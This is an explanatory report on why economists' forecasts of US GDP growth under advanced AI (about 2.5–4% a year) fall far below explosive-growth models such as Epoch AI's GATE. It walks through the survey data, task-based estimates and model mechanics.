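# Economists' forecasts of GDP growth under advanced AI, and why they fall below explosive-growth models

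## Growth rates and the range of AI growth forecasts

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all the goods and services an economy produces in a year, and GDP growth is its yearly percentage rise after inflation. US growth has averaged about 3% a year since 1947, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026), the nonpartisan agency that forecasts for Congress, projects 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036. That figure already includes some boost from artificial intelligence (AI), which partly offsets the slow growth of an ageing workforce.

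Forecasts of how much more AI could add to growth vary widely. In surveys about US growth with advanced AI, economists and trained forecasters give median answers between about 2.5% and 4% a year. Some economic models of the same technology produce growth of 20% to 30% or more. This is close to what the literature calls explosive growth, in which world output rises by over 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. The gap comes partly from disagreement about AI and the economy, and partly from comparing figures that measure different things.

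### Reading a growth rate

Growth compounds, so modest differences in the rate become large differences in output. An economy growing at an annual rate g doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g) years, which is about 28 years at 2.5%, 20 at 3.5%, 7 at 10%, and under 3 at 30%. At 30%, the economy would be nearly fourteen times its original size after a decade.

Most forecasters state AI's effect in percentage points added to the growth that would have happened anyway. A rise from 2% to 3% is only one percentage point but means 50% more growth, so even fractions of a point matter. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) at the OECD estimate that AI's contribution to annual labour productivity growth is 0.4 to 1.3 points in the most exposed large economies. Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026) applies the top figure to US GDP of about $32 trillion and calculates that output would be $416 billion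 higher than otherwise after one year and more than $4 trillion higher after ten.

Labour productivity is output per hour of work. Total factor productivity (TFP), the usual measure of technical progress, is output per unit of labour and capital combined. The same advance in AI raises TFP by less than labour productivity, because better technology also leads firms to invest in equipment that lets workers produce more. In an earlier OECD paper, Filippucci, Gal and Schief's *Miracle or Myth* (2024), the same set of scenarios adds 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth and 0.4 to 0.9 points to labour productivity growth. GDP growth is roughly labour productivity growth plus growth in hours worked. For example, Goldman Sachs' *What Is the US Economy's Potential Growth Rate?* (2025) adds about 0.3 points from a larger workforce to productivity growth of 1.7% to forecast potential GDP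 growth of about 2.1% a year through 2029.

The median of a survey is the middle answer, and the 90th percentile is the value that nine answers in ten fall below. Some surveys also ask each forecaster for percentiles of their own. A forecaster's 90th percentile is the growth rate they think actual growth has a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. A conditional forecast describes what would happen if a stated scenario came true. An unconditional forecast reflects everything the forecaster believes, including how likely the scenario is. For example, someone who expects 5% growth if AI advances very fast and 2% otherwise, and who gives the fast case a 10% chance, has an unconditional average of 2.3%. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked for both kinds of forecast in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the largest source of survey evidence here.

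### A larger economy or a faster-growing one

A technology can raise the level of output once, or it can raise the growth rate permanently. Suppose that after ten years AI has made the economy 10% larger than it would otherwise have been. Growth was about one percentage point a year faster during that decade. If growth then returns to its old rate, the economy stays 10% larger. If the extra point lasts, the first ten years of data look the same, but the economy is more than 60% larger after fifty years.

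Most of the low estimates describe a rise in the level of output rather than a lasting rise in its growth rate. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, projects both for the United States. AI adds 0.01 percentage points to total factor productivity growth in 2025 and 0.18 in 2030. Its contribution peaks at about 0.2 points in 2032, then fades as firms run out of profitable new uses. Output is 1.5% higher than without AI by 2035, nearly 3% higher by 2055 and 3.7% higher by 2075. Growth stays just under 0.04 points higher permanently, because the sectors most exposed to AI already have faster productivity growth and come to make up more of the economy.

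Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, also expect the boost to growth to fade once the whole economy has adopted AI. They expect a lasting rise in growth only if AI also speeds up the discovery of new ideas, and they leave that effect out of their estimates because they consider its size and timing too uncertain. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2023) include it. They first calculate an 18% gain in the level of output over ten years, assuming that AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive and that cognitive work accounts for 60% of value in the economy. When they also add one percentage point of permanently faster growth, output nearly doubles in twenty years, compared with a 33% rise in their baseline.

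Headlines often omit the distinction between the level of GDP and its growth rate. Goldman Sachs' *Generative AI could raise global GDP by 7 percent* refers to an increase in the level, which adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth if spread over ten years. Fortune (2026) reported that the CBO expects US output to be 1% higher in 2036 than it would have been without AI, which adds a tenth of a percentage point a year.

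### The published range

In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham lists fourteen forecasts published between March 2023 and September 2025. Their "Annual Excess Growth", as the column is headed, ranges from 0.07% to 30%. The lowest figure comes from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, whose estimate first circulated in 2024 and later appeared in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025). The highest comes from GATE, a simulation by the research group Epoch AI, and the next highest, 18%, from a model by Korinek and Suh in which machines take over all work within twenty years. However, these top two figures are total growth rates, so the column mixes them with estimates of how much AI would add to growth.

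The fourteen forecasts are also not independent of one another. To get the 2.5% listed for the Bank for International Settlements, its economists assumed a productivity gain of 1.5 percentage points a year, drawn from Goldman Sachs and from Baily and colleagues, and then calculated its effect on output.

Goldman Sachs has published two very different figures for the United States. *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* repeats the bank's estimate of 1.5 points of productivity growth, one of the best-known optimistic figures, which assumes widespread adoption over ten years. Yet it adds only 0.4 points to the bank's forecast of GDP growth by 2034. The bank's economists set the lower figure because their existing forecasts already assumed continuing technical progress, so adding all of AI's gains would count some of them twice, and because underlying productivity growth tends to slow as countries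 develop. They were also cautious about how soon adoption would spread. By October 2025 the bank expected total potential growth of 2.3% in the early 2030s, little faster than today's growth.

The table adds a newer study from Anthropic's research institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*.

| Source | Yearly figure | Measure | Total or addition | Economy and period |
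|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | about 0.07 points | TFP | Addition | US, ten years |
| Arnon, Penn Wharton | about 0.15 points on average | TFP | Addition | US, to 2035 |
| *Miracle or Myth*, OECD | 0.25–0.6 points | TFP | Addition | US, ten years |
| Goldman Sachs, growth forecast | 0.4 points | GDP | Addition | US, by 2034 |
| Filippucci and colleagues, OECD | 0.4–1.3 points | Labour productivity | Addition | Highly exposed G7 countries, ten years |
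| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68 points | TFP | Addition | Advanced economies, ten years |
| Goldman Sachs, widespread adoption | 1.5 points | Labour productivity | Addition | US, ten years |
| Goldman Sachs, potential growth | 2.3% | GDP | Total | US, early 2030s |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | 15% | GDP | Total | US, 2030 |
| Korinek and Suh | 18% | GDP | Total | Advanced economy, full automation in 20 years |
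| Epoch AI's GATE | about 30% | GDP | Total | World, by 2035 |

Public comparisons often don't account for the last two columns. For example, AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) charts US GDP to 2035 under nine forecasts, but according to its note, it applies GATE's global growth rate to the United States.

The estimates differ twentyfold as additions to growth, but they are much closer when converted to total growth. The conversion assumes 2% annual growth without AI and multiplies TFP gains by about 1.5, the factor Cunningham lists for Aghion and Bunel, to get labour productivity gains. Acemoglu's estimate then implies total growth of about 2.1% a year, Aghion and Bunel's about 3%, and Goldman Sachs' widespread-adoption figure about 3.5%. The upper part of this range overlaps with the survey medians, but all of it is far below the figures of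 15% and above.

### How the low estimates work

Acemoglu, Aghion and Bunel, and Arnon all use one formula. It treats the economy as a collection of tasks, such as answering a customer's call or drafting a letter, and relies on a result called Hulten's theorem. When an activity becomes slightly cheaper to carry out, economy-wide TFP rises by the proportional saving times the activity's share of GDP. If tasks worth 5% of GDP become 20% cheaper, TFP rises by 1%. For AI the formula has four terms:

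TFP gain = share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI × share of those tasks worth automating × saving in labour costs × labour's share of the cost

Acemoglu took the first term, 20%, from a task-by-task rating of what language models could do. The second, 23%, came from a study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues, who estimated how often US firms would save money by automating a visual task at the prices of the time. Together they imply that AI affects 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6% of the economy within ten years. For the third term he averaged two experiments, one in which ChatGPT sped up professional writing by 40% and one in which an AI assistant raised the output of customer-service staff by 14%. The resulting 27% applies only to labour, which makes up 57% of the cost of these tasks, so the total cost falls by 0.27 × 0.57 = 15.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 15.4% gives 0.71% over ten years, or 0.07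 points a year. (The comparison in MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* uses a labour share of 53.5% and arrives at 0.66%.)

Acemoglu thought even this estimate was too high. The experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn and have clear measures of success. Much of the remaining work, such as diagnosing a patient, depends on context. After allowing for these harder tasks, he lowered his estimate to less than 0.53%.

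Aghion and Bunel kept the formula and the labour share and changed the other three inputs:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 points a year

Their exposure figure of 60% comes from a study of the abilities each job requires rather than its individual tasks. They raised the share worth automating to 50% because computing costs had been falling by about 22% a year, which makes more tasks profitable to automate over time. They raised the average cost saving to 40% by adding a third experiment, in which programmers with an AI assistant worked 56% faster. The three changes multiply the result by roughly 3, 2.2 and 1.5, or about tenfold together.

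The second change is the most persuasive, since a fixed 23% is right only if AI becomes no cheaper to use in ten years. The other two are more open to doubt. The 60% is a share of tasks, which Aghion and Bunel assume is close to the share of GDP. Acemoglu had left out the programming experiment because it tested a single, narrowly defined job. Aghion and Bunel also ran the formula with the lowest and highest inputs they found in the literature, and got a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year. As a cross-check, they looked at two earlier technology booms. Productivity growth rose by 1.3 points in Europe's electricity boom of the 1920s and by 0.8 points in the American computer boom around 2000.

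Arnon got 40% from the same ratings that Acemoglu used to get 20%, mainly because he included tasks of which AI could do between 50% and 90%, which Acemoglu had excluded. He kept the 23%, assumed a labour saving that starts at 25% and grows to 40% over the coming decades, and added a term for gradual adoption, modelled on computers, the internet and other earlier technologies. The OECD economists extended the method to whole sectors. Cheaper output in one sector lowers costs in the sectors that buy from it, which increases the gain. However, sectors with little productivity growth come to take a larger share of GDP, which reduces the gain.

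The 2024 estimates by Acemoglu and by Aghion and Bunel are calibrated to the AI of their time. Their cost savings come from experiments, dating from 2023 or earlier, that tested chatbots and coding assistants helping a person with one task, not AI agents completing long projects on their own. Newer inputs give larger estimates. Anthropic's Economic Index, which applies the same framework to records of how people use its model Claude, estimates 0.7 to 1.8 points a year, according to the blog post *AI Economics* (2026). Better data cannot fix the formula's other limits. Hulten's theorem is accurate only for small changes, and the calculation leaves out new products and any effect of AI on research.

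### Medians, estimates and scenarios

In public debate, people tend to compare three kinds of growth figure as if they measured the same thing. A survey median, such as the 2.5% growth in Karger and colleagues, summarises what a group of people believe. It reflects their doubts about whether powerful AI will arrive at all, and can be low even when many respondents see a real chance of very fast growth.

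A calibrated estimate, such as Acemoglu's 0.07 points, is calculated from measured inputs. It holds only while AI's abilities, costs and spread stay near those inputs, so it is a forecast of technology and adoption as much as of economics. Its author might not estimate how likely those values are to change. Aghion and Bunel calculated their "median estimate" of 0.68 points from the inputs they preferred, not from the views of a group of forecasters.

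A model scenario works out what would follow if certain assumptions held. Korinek and colleagues state that their scenarios "are not predictions" and give them no probabilities. Their 15% is the growth rate that the extreme scenario reaches by 2030. US GDP that year is 32% higher in that scenario than without AI, an average of under 5 extra percentage points of growth a year since 2024, and almost all of the divergence comes after 2027. To compare the 15% with a survey median, one also has to ask how likely the scenario is and how long such growth would last.

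## What economists and forecasters predict when surveyed

Karger and colleagues asked the same people how likely very capable AI is by 2030 and how fast the US economy would grow if it arrived. The researchers, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities, surveyed them between October 2025 and February 2026. Each group's median unconditional forecast was for growth of between 2.4% and 3% a year. When respondents assumed the fastest AI scenario, the medians rose to between 3.3% and 5.3%.

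### Who took part

The results come from 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The AI experts work at AI companies or on AI policy at research institutes. The superforecasters have a record of exceptional accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The survey took eight hours on average, and economists and AI experts earned $100 an hour. The researchers also offered prizes for the best written explanations.

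Of the economists, 43 study growth and technological change and 24 study the economics of AI. The researchers also invited well-known economists, including Nobel laureates, but only two people from that group are in the final sample.

The researchers invited 4,866 economists and AI experts. Only 147 (3%) completed the survey, and 121 of those met the criteria for inclusion. The economists who answered were younger, less often cited and more often European than those invited, so the researchers reweighted their answers by experience and continent. This left the economists' unconditional forecast at 2.5% but lowered their forecast for the late 2040s in the fastest scenario from 4.0% to 3.5%. The weights cannot correct for any differences in opinion about AI between the economists who answered and those of similar experience and continent who did not.

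### The scenarios and the growth question

The three scenarios describe what AI can do at the end of 2030:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's | Automated labs with human assistants make rapid but incremental advances | Years of research take days, weeks or months |
| Freelance software jobs | About half of those that take a person 8 hours | Almost all of those that take up to 5 days | No human freelancer can do better |
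| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that a mainstream publisher would release after normal editing | Novels of Pulitzer Prize quality |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, more slowly than most people | Do so in any US home, as fast as most people | Clean up and fix the plumbing in any home in the world, faster than most people |

In the scenarios, a capability counts only if AI can do the task about as reliably as a human professional, at a computing cost no higher than that person's pay for the same time. The scenarios don't specify adoption, and the instructions reminded respondents that regulation, social norms or slow integration could keep businesses from using what AI can do.

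Respondents estimated the probability that each scenario would get the most votes from an expert panel choosing the one that best matched the world at the end of 2030. On average, economists gave slow progress 39%, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. Superforecasters gave rapid progress an average of 13%, AI experts 16% and the public 18%.

For the growth question, respondents forecast the annualized change in real US GDP over two five-year periods, from the start of 2025 to the start of 2030 and from the start of 2045 to the start of 2050. For the unconditional forecast and the rapid scenario, they also gave their 10th and 90th percentiles. The table shows the median forecasts, with the median 10th and 90th percentiles in brackets.

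| Group | Period | Unconditional | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2025–2029 | 2.5% (1.0–4.0) | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% (1.2–5.5) |
| Economists | 2045–2049 | 2.5% (0.4–5.0) | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% (1.0–7.0) |
| AI experts | 2025–2029 | 2.5% (1.2–4.4) | 2.3% | 3.0% | 3.7% (2.2–6.5) |
| AI experts | 2045–2049 | 3.0% (1.2–5.3) | 2.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% (2.3–9.3) |
| Superforecasters | 2025–2029 | 2.5% (1.0–4.0) | 2.2% | 2.6% | 3.7% (2.0–6.0) |
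| Superforecasters | 2045–2049 | 2.5% (1.0–5.0) | 2.2% | 2.6% | 4.0% (1.0–7.0) |
| Public | 2025–2029 | 2.4% (1.0–3.9) | 2.0% | 2.7% | 3.5% (2.0–6.0) |
| Public | 2045–2049 | 3.0% (1.0–5.0) | 2.2% | 3.0% | 4.5% (2.5–7.1) |

Doubts about AI progress explain little of why the economists' unconditional forecasts are low. Weighting their median forecasts for 2025–2029 in the three scenarios by the average probability they gave each scenario yields 2.5% growth, the same as their unconditional median. If the typical economist became certain of the rapid scenario, their forecast would rise by only 0.8 percentage points.

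Some forecasts were much higher than the medians. In the rapid scenario, about a quarter of AI experts gave a central forecast of 10% or more for GDP growth in 2045–2049. For 2025–2029, 23% of economists, 29% of superforecasters and 36% of AI experts expected growth of at least 5%.

### Comparison with official forecasts and past growth

The economists' forecast of 2.5% growth is close to the US average of 2.4% from 2021 to 2025, but higher than most professional forecasts. Karger and colleagues compared it with nine other forecasts for 2025–2029. Eight of these, including those from the CBO, the Federal Reserve, the International Monetary Fund and Goldman Sachs, are between 1.9% and 2.1%. The ninth, from the White House budget office, is 2.8%.

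The difference is larger for the late 2040s, when two long-range forecasts put growth at 1.3% and 1.6%. Official forecasters expect growth to slow as the population ages, so economists who expect it to stay at 2.5% are optimistic by comparison.

The median economist expects total factor productivity to grow by 1.2% a year in 2025–2029 and 1.5% in 2045–2049, compared with about 1% recently. In the rapid scenario, the figures are 2.0% and 2.5%.

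GDP growth of 3.5% would be fast by recent standards. The United States last had a decade of growth above that rate in 1992–2001, according to the summary that Karger and colleagues published with the paper. Growth averaged about 4.1% from 1951 to 1973, when the population was growing faster. If growth follows the economists' rapid-scenario medians, the economy in 2050 will be 25% larger than if it follows their unconditional medians.

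### The economists' reasons

In their written explanations, economists most often said that powerful AI would have a modest effect because new technologies spread slowly and unevenly. Several compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. One pointed out that the median manufacturing company took 50 years to switch to electricity. This economist expected AI to spread faster, but still too slowly for dramatic changes within five years. Another noted that power plants and robots must be built first.

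The supply of energy, chips and data centres could also limit how much AI companies deploy, however good the technology is. Other economists expected an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars and climate change to offset part of AI's contribution. One economist with a relatively high forecast of 4% for 2025–2029 expected AI to add about two percentage points to growth by 2030, but expected these pressures to pull growth down.

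The delays are a strong argument against a large boost to growth in 2030, but a weaker one for the late 2040s, when businesses would have had about 15 years to adopt the rapid scenario's AI. For that period, some economists argued instead that the boost would be temporary. One thought AI would have most of its effect on the level of output within 25 years, after which growth would differ little between the scenarios. Another expected growth to fall back once most industries had adopted the technology.

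In their summary, Karger and colleagues report that some economists also doubted a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. This is a good reason to start from a low forecast. However, the rapid scenario assumes machines that surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks, which is also unprecedented, so history is a less reliable guide than usual.

Some respondents thought that rapid progress could damage the economy through social unrest, war or loss of control over AI. Others expected many people to stop working. In the rapid scenario, the median economist forecast that the share of adults working or looking for work would fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050. This fall helps explain why economists expected labour productivity to grow by 4.0% a year in the late 2040s but GDP by only 3.5%.

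One economist, who forecast growth of only 1.5% for 2025–2029, argued that much of AI's benefit would not show up in GDP. Many uses of ChatGPT involve no additional sale, and cheaper medical diagnoses could lower the measured value of diagnostic work. The economist also thought greater inequality would hold back consumer demand.

Respondents with the highest forecasts gave more weight to AI's effect on research. They expected breakthroughs in science and technology to outweigh demographic and political pressures. Some also questioned whether US GDP would still be a useful measure, for example if economic activity expanded into space.

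### How the question and the sample affect the results

The survey's dates make the forecasts lower than they might otherwise be. The rapid scenario describes AI at the end of 2030, but the first five-year growth period ends at the beginning of 2030. Most of that period therefore comes well before AI reaches the abilities in the scenario, and its first year was over before the survey closed. Even a sudden boom would raise the average only moderately. If the economy grew by 2.4% a year for four years and then by 30% in the fifth, the average would be 7.4%.

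The second period leaves out the years from 2030 to 2045, when a boom might occur. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy in the 2030s and growth to slow afterward could give a low forecast for 2045–2049. The scenarios are also less informative this far ahead, because they specify only what AI can do in 2030. One economist expected AI to reach the rapid scenario's level by 2050 whichever scenario held in 2030.

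Percentiles can also miss small chances of extreme growth. Someone who gives 30% growth a one-in-twenty chance could still report a 90th percentile of 5%.

Respondents saw a chart of past growth rates while they made their forecasts. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that this may have kept the forecasts too close to the historical figures. They did not test this by hiding the chart from some respondents, so the size of any effect is unknown.

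The researchers also checked the answers for errors. They invited experts to reconsider if their central growth forecasts were below −2% or above 30%, or if their answers seemed inconsistent, but made clear that nobody had to change a forecast. They then excluded people whose unconditional forecast still lay outside the range of their three scenario forecasts. These steps lowered the economists' rapid-scenario median for 2025–2029 from 3.5% to 3.3%, and the superforecasters' median for 2045–2049 from 4.5% to 4.0%. These changes are too small to explain the gap between the survey forecasts and explosive-growth models.

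For some of their analysis, the researchers fitted a bell curve to each person's percentiles, combined the curves and capped growth at 10%. The cap kept a few extreme answers from dominating their measure of uncertainty, but the combined distributions therefore do not show how high the highest forecasts were. The cap does not affect the medians in the table.

The effect of the low response rate is harder to assess. The researchers listed 2,209 people at AI companies, before removing duplicates, and only 30 completed the survey. In Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, suspects that those who saw the least impact from AI were the most willing to take time away from work. The opposite bias is also possible, since people who expect little from AI have less reason to spend eight hours on a survey about it.

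Karger and colleagues accept that their sample may not include the most extreme views in the industry. However, their data suggest that adding people who differ only in expecting faster AI progress would change little. Under the rapid scenario, economists who gave it an above-median probability forecast 3.3% growth for 2025–2029, compared with 3.5% among the rest. For 2045–2049 they forecast 4.0%, compared with 3.3%, which is still far from explosive growth. To change the results much, the missing people would probably have to hold different views of how AI affects the economy, which was also the larger source of disagreement among those who answered.

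### Other surveys

Many surveys about AI do not ask for a growth rate, so their results cannot be compared directly with figures such as 2.5% or 30%. Karger and colleagues describe two of the best known. The Clark Center, which regularly polls leading US economists, asked its panel whether AI would substantially increase growth over the next decade. Most agreed that AI would raise productivity but were uncertain by how much. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers about AI's abilities, and the median respondent expected AI to outperform humans at all tasks by 2047.

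The closest comparison is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys economists, computer scientists, AI company staff and policy researchers every month. In February 2026, it gave 231 experts a shorter version of the main survey, with the same three scenarios. LEAP's median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main survey, and its median AI expert gave it 23%, compared with 15%. The difference may reflect the different mix of people, or the timing, since the main survey began four months earlier.

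The growth forecasts barely changed. For 2025–2029, LEAP's economists gave a median of 2.5%, and 3.0% in the rapid scenario, slightly below the main survey's 3.3%. For the later period, their medians were 3.0% and 4.0%, half a point higher than in the main survey. Computer scientists, whom the main survey did not include as a group, were more optimistic about the near term. Their median for the rapid scenario was 5.0% in 2025–2029 and 5.5% in the later period.

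McCluskey recalls that the later LEAP forecasts were for average growth over the whole period from 2030 to 2050. If so, they would include any boom in the 2030s, and the years missing from the main survey could not explain the economists' low medians.

In LEAP, McCluskey forecast GDP growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050, with a 10th percentile of 11% and a 90th percentile of 85%. The forecast appears to be unconditional, as Bayesian Investor compares it with the other respondents' unconditional medians. Growth of 32% a year would make the economy more than 250 times larger in twenty years. McCluskey gave rapid AI progress a 49% chance, the highest of any superforecaster, but his growth forecast depended little on the exact scenario. In both the moderate and the rapid scenario, he expected AI and robots to replace most human labour during the 2030s.

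McCluskey disagrees with the economists mainly about what happens after 2030. He expects AI's effect on the wider economy to become obvious only around early 2030. After that, he thinks, new companies run mostly by AI could displace existing ones, so the slow spread of earlier technologies would be a poor guide. A growing population normally raises output by adding workers, and AI that can do human work would have the same effect much faster. Growth would then depend on how quickly factories could build more robots, and McCluskey thinks manufacturing can expand by well over 20% a year.

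## How GATE and related models reach growth above 20%

The models with the highest growth figures also rest on McCluskey's argument that AI able to do human work would act like a fast-growing population. Companies can build more machines by investing, but the world's labour force grows slowly. As machines accumulate, there are fewer workers per machine, so each extra machine adds less to output, which limits growth however much an economy invests. If AI can do the workers' jobs, companies can build AI workers as well as machines. Doubling both doubles output, and part of that output can be invested in further expansion.

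*Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, a 2021 Coefficient Giving report by Tom Davidson, connects this argument to economic history. For a long time, higher output supported a larger population, which produced more goods and ideas, so growth accelerated. In the late 19th century, birth rates fell in the richest countries and higher output no longer led to more workers, a link that AI could restore.

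### Erdil and Besiroglu's review

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, reviewed the arguments for and against such growth. They use the usual 30% threshold for explosive growth but measure it against the highest output of any earlier year, so a rebound from a crash does not count. They think there is about an even chance that both widespread automation and explosive growth will happen by 2100, which implies at least an even chance of explosive growth if widespread automation happens.

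Erdil and Besiroglu first argue that research could keep growth accelerating. They write output as Y = A × K^β, where A is technology, K is everything companies can build, including AI workers, and β measures how strongly output responds to K. If β is 1, doubling K doubles output. Spending on research also raises A, but new ideas become harder to find. Using estimates for the US economy, they calculate that growth would keep accelerating as long as β is above 0.68. Land or other scarce inputs could therefore pull β well below 1 without preventing acceleration.

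The second argument assumes no technical progress. If AI workers are cheap enough, building more of them is sufficient for 30% growth. Using 2023 chip prices and an estimate of the human brain's computing power, Erdil and Besiroglu put the cost of an AI worker at about $15,000. At that cost, 30% growth would require investing about 20% of the economy's output, a normal rate for Western countries. But if matching a brain takes ten times as much computing power, an AI worker would cost $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produces. Falling chip prices would lower the cost, but the calculation leaves out the cost of robots.

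The third argument needs only a one-time rise in the level of output. Automating most tasks could make the economy many times larger, and if this happened quickly, growth would exceed 30% for a while. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this the least robust of the three arguments because the same gain could arrive slowly. In one of their examples, output rises 10,000-fold over 80 years, or about 12% a year. Growth would reach 30% a year only if the same rise took about 35 years or less. They think the transition could plausibly take 30 to 40 years at most, so even by their own estimate, growth could be close to the 30% threshold.

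"Explosive Growth from AI Automation: A Review of the Arguments" rates most of the objections it examines as "unlikely" to prevent explosive growth, including regulation, shortages of land and energy, and difficulty in making AI reliable. Several of these obstacles could occur together, though, and the paper acknowledges that predicting explosive growth means applying economic models far outside the conditions in which they have been tested.

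### How GATE works

Erdil also started the GATE project at Epoch AI. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes a simulation of the world economy in which AI investment, automation and output affect one another:

1. **Investment buys computing power.** Money goes into chips and data centres, and into research on better chips and algorithms. Better algorithms make all existing computers more useful, while better chip designs improve only new purchases. Expanding quickly costs disproportionately more than expanding slowly, and about 30% of computing hardware needs replacing each year.
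2. **Computing power automates tasks.** Training AI with more computing power lets it do more kinds of work. Above a threshold, each tenfold increase automates the same additional share of tasks, until AI can do all of them. The remaining computing power runs "digital workers". By default, the hardest tasks need a billion times as much computing power per digital worker as the easiest.
3. **Output rises and pays for more investment.** Digital workers add to the human workforce. Part of the extra output goes into chips, research and ordinary capital, and the cycle repeats.

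An imaginary planner who knows how automation will unfold divides output between consumption and each type of investment to give people the most valuable consumption over time.

GATE calculates world output with this production function:

Y = A × T^(1−α−μ) × K^α × F^μ

Y is output and A is total factor productivity, which stays constant. K is physical capital other than computers, and F is a fixed supply of land and natural resources. T is the combined labour of people and AI. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. By default α is 0.35 and μ is 0, so a 1% rise in T raises output by about 0.65%, and the fixed supply of land and natural resources does not limit output.

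The combined labour input comes from a second formula, the task aggregator:

T = (∫ T_i^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

Tasks are labelled by i, which runs from 0 for the easiest to automate to 1 for the hardest. T_i is the amount of labour on task i. This labour includes digital workers if AI can do the task, and only people if it cannot. The integral ∫ sums over all tasks. ρ (rho) describes how well more work on one task can make up for less on another. If ρ were 1, any task could fully replace any other.

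In GATE, ρ is always negative, so tasks complement one another, as design and construction do in building a house. A large number raised to a negative power is close to zero, so when AI makes labour on a task almost unlimited, that task's term in the sum nearly vanishes. T then depends on the tasks that people still do, which are the bottlenecks. The more negative ρ is, the less the economy gains from abundant labour on the automated tasks.

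### A worked example

Suppose AI can do 30% of tasks and supplies unlimited labour for them. The people who did this work move to the other 70% of tasks, so each of those gets 1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43 times as much labour as before. The automated tasks drop out of the sum. With GATE's default ρ of −0.65, combined labour rises by a factor of:

(0.7 × 1.43^−0.65)^(1/−0.65) ≈ 2.47

Even unlimited AI labour on nearly a third of tasks multiplies combined labour by only about 2.47. If capital stays fixed and the exponent on labour is 0.6, slightly below GATE's default, output rises by 72% (2.47^0.6 = 1.72).

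This adds about 20 percentage points to annual growth if it is spread over 3 years, but less than 3 if it is spread over 20. The table shows the results for other shares of automated tasks, and how much smaller the gain is if ρ is −2.

| Tasks automated | Output multiple, ρ = −0.65 | Added growth over 3 years | Added growth over 20 years | Output multiple, ρ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.7 | 20% a year | 2.7% a year | 1.4 |
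| 50% | 2.9 | 42% a year | 5.4% a year | 1.9 |
| 70% | 6.3 | 84% a year | 9.6% a year | 3.0 |
| 90% | 33 | 222% a year | 19% a year | 7.9 |

The gains increase sharply as automation nears completion, because each newly automated task removes one of the few remaining bottlenecks and frees more workers for the remaining tasks. The example leaves out new investment in capital, which would make the gains larger. If capital grew in proportion to output, automating 30% of tasks would raise output by about 147%. With fixed capital, the gain is 72%, but it would be only 39% if displaced workers could not change tasks.

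The value of ρ is hard to measure. Epoch AI took its default from estimates of how easily capital and labour replace each other across the whole economy. These estimates describe past substitution between people and machines, but it might be harder to substitute a task AI can do for one it cannot. The GATE software accepts values from −5 to −0.2.

### GATE's results

In GATE's default simulation, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho (2025), two members of the project, report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth can exceed 20% when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and that it passes 30% when AI has automated about 50% to 70%. They had not expected such large effects while AI was still far from automating every task.

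The worked example helps explain this result, because automating 30% of tasks produces growth of about 20% only if it happens within a few years. In GATE's default simulation, growth surges within the first five years. Growth in the model therefore depends as much on how fast automation happens as on how strong the bottlenecks are. Potlogea and Ho also tried much stronger bottlenecks and found that these typically did not prevent a large acceleration.

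The developers built three optional additions that make the model more cautious:

- **An R&D wedge.** Companies capture only part of the benefit of their research because others can use their ideas. The planner therefore undervalues research, by a factor of ten in the reported simulation, and invests less in it.
- **Investor uncertainty.** The planner sees a 50% chance that AI will never automate more than 30% of tasks.
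- **No labour reallocation.** People whose task AI takes over cannot move to another, so the remaining tasks hold back output more.

With all three in place, growth is still 12% when AI has automated 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their 20th-century peaks. It becomes explosive around full automation.

This is good evidence that the result does not depend on perfect foresight or on workers changing jobs easily. It is weaker evidence about the real economy, because the additions keep the most important assumption, that AI will eventually be able to do every task. This is always true in the simulation, even if the planner doubts it.

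### The model's limits

Potlogea and Ho consider 23% growth in 2027 "extremely unlikely" and use GATE for qualitative lessons, not precise predictions. According to the model's documentation, also from Epoch AI, its results are not the group's own forecasts. Erdil's timeline is much longer than the default simulation's. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2026, Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation.

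One reason for the high growth rates is that the planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, nearly a quarter of world output. The technical paper estimates that major AI companies spent about $200 billion in 2024. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so automating their work even slightly sooner could justify an enormous investment. With the R&D wedge and investor uncertainty added, initial AI investment is still about 15% of world output.

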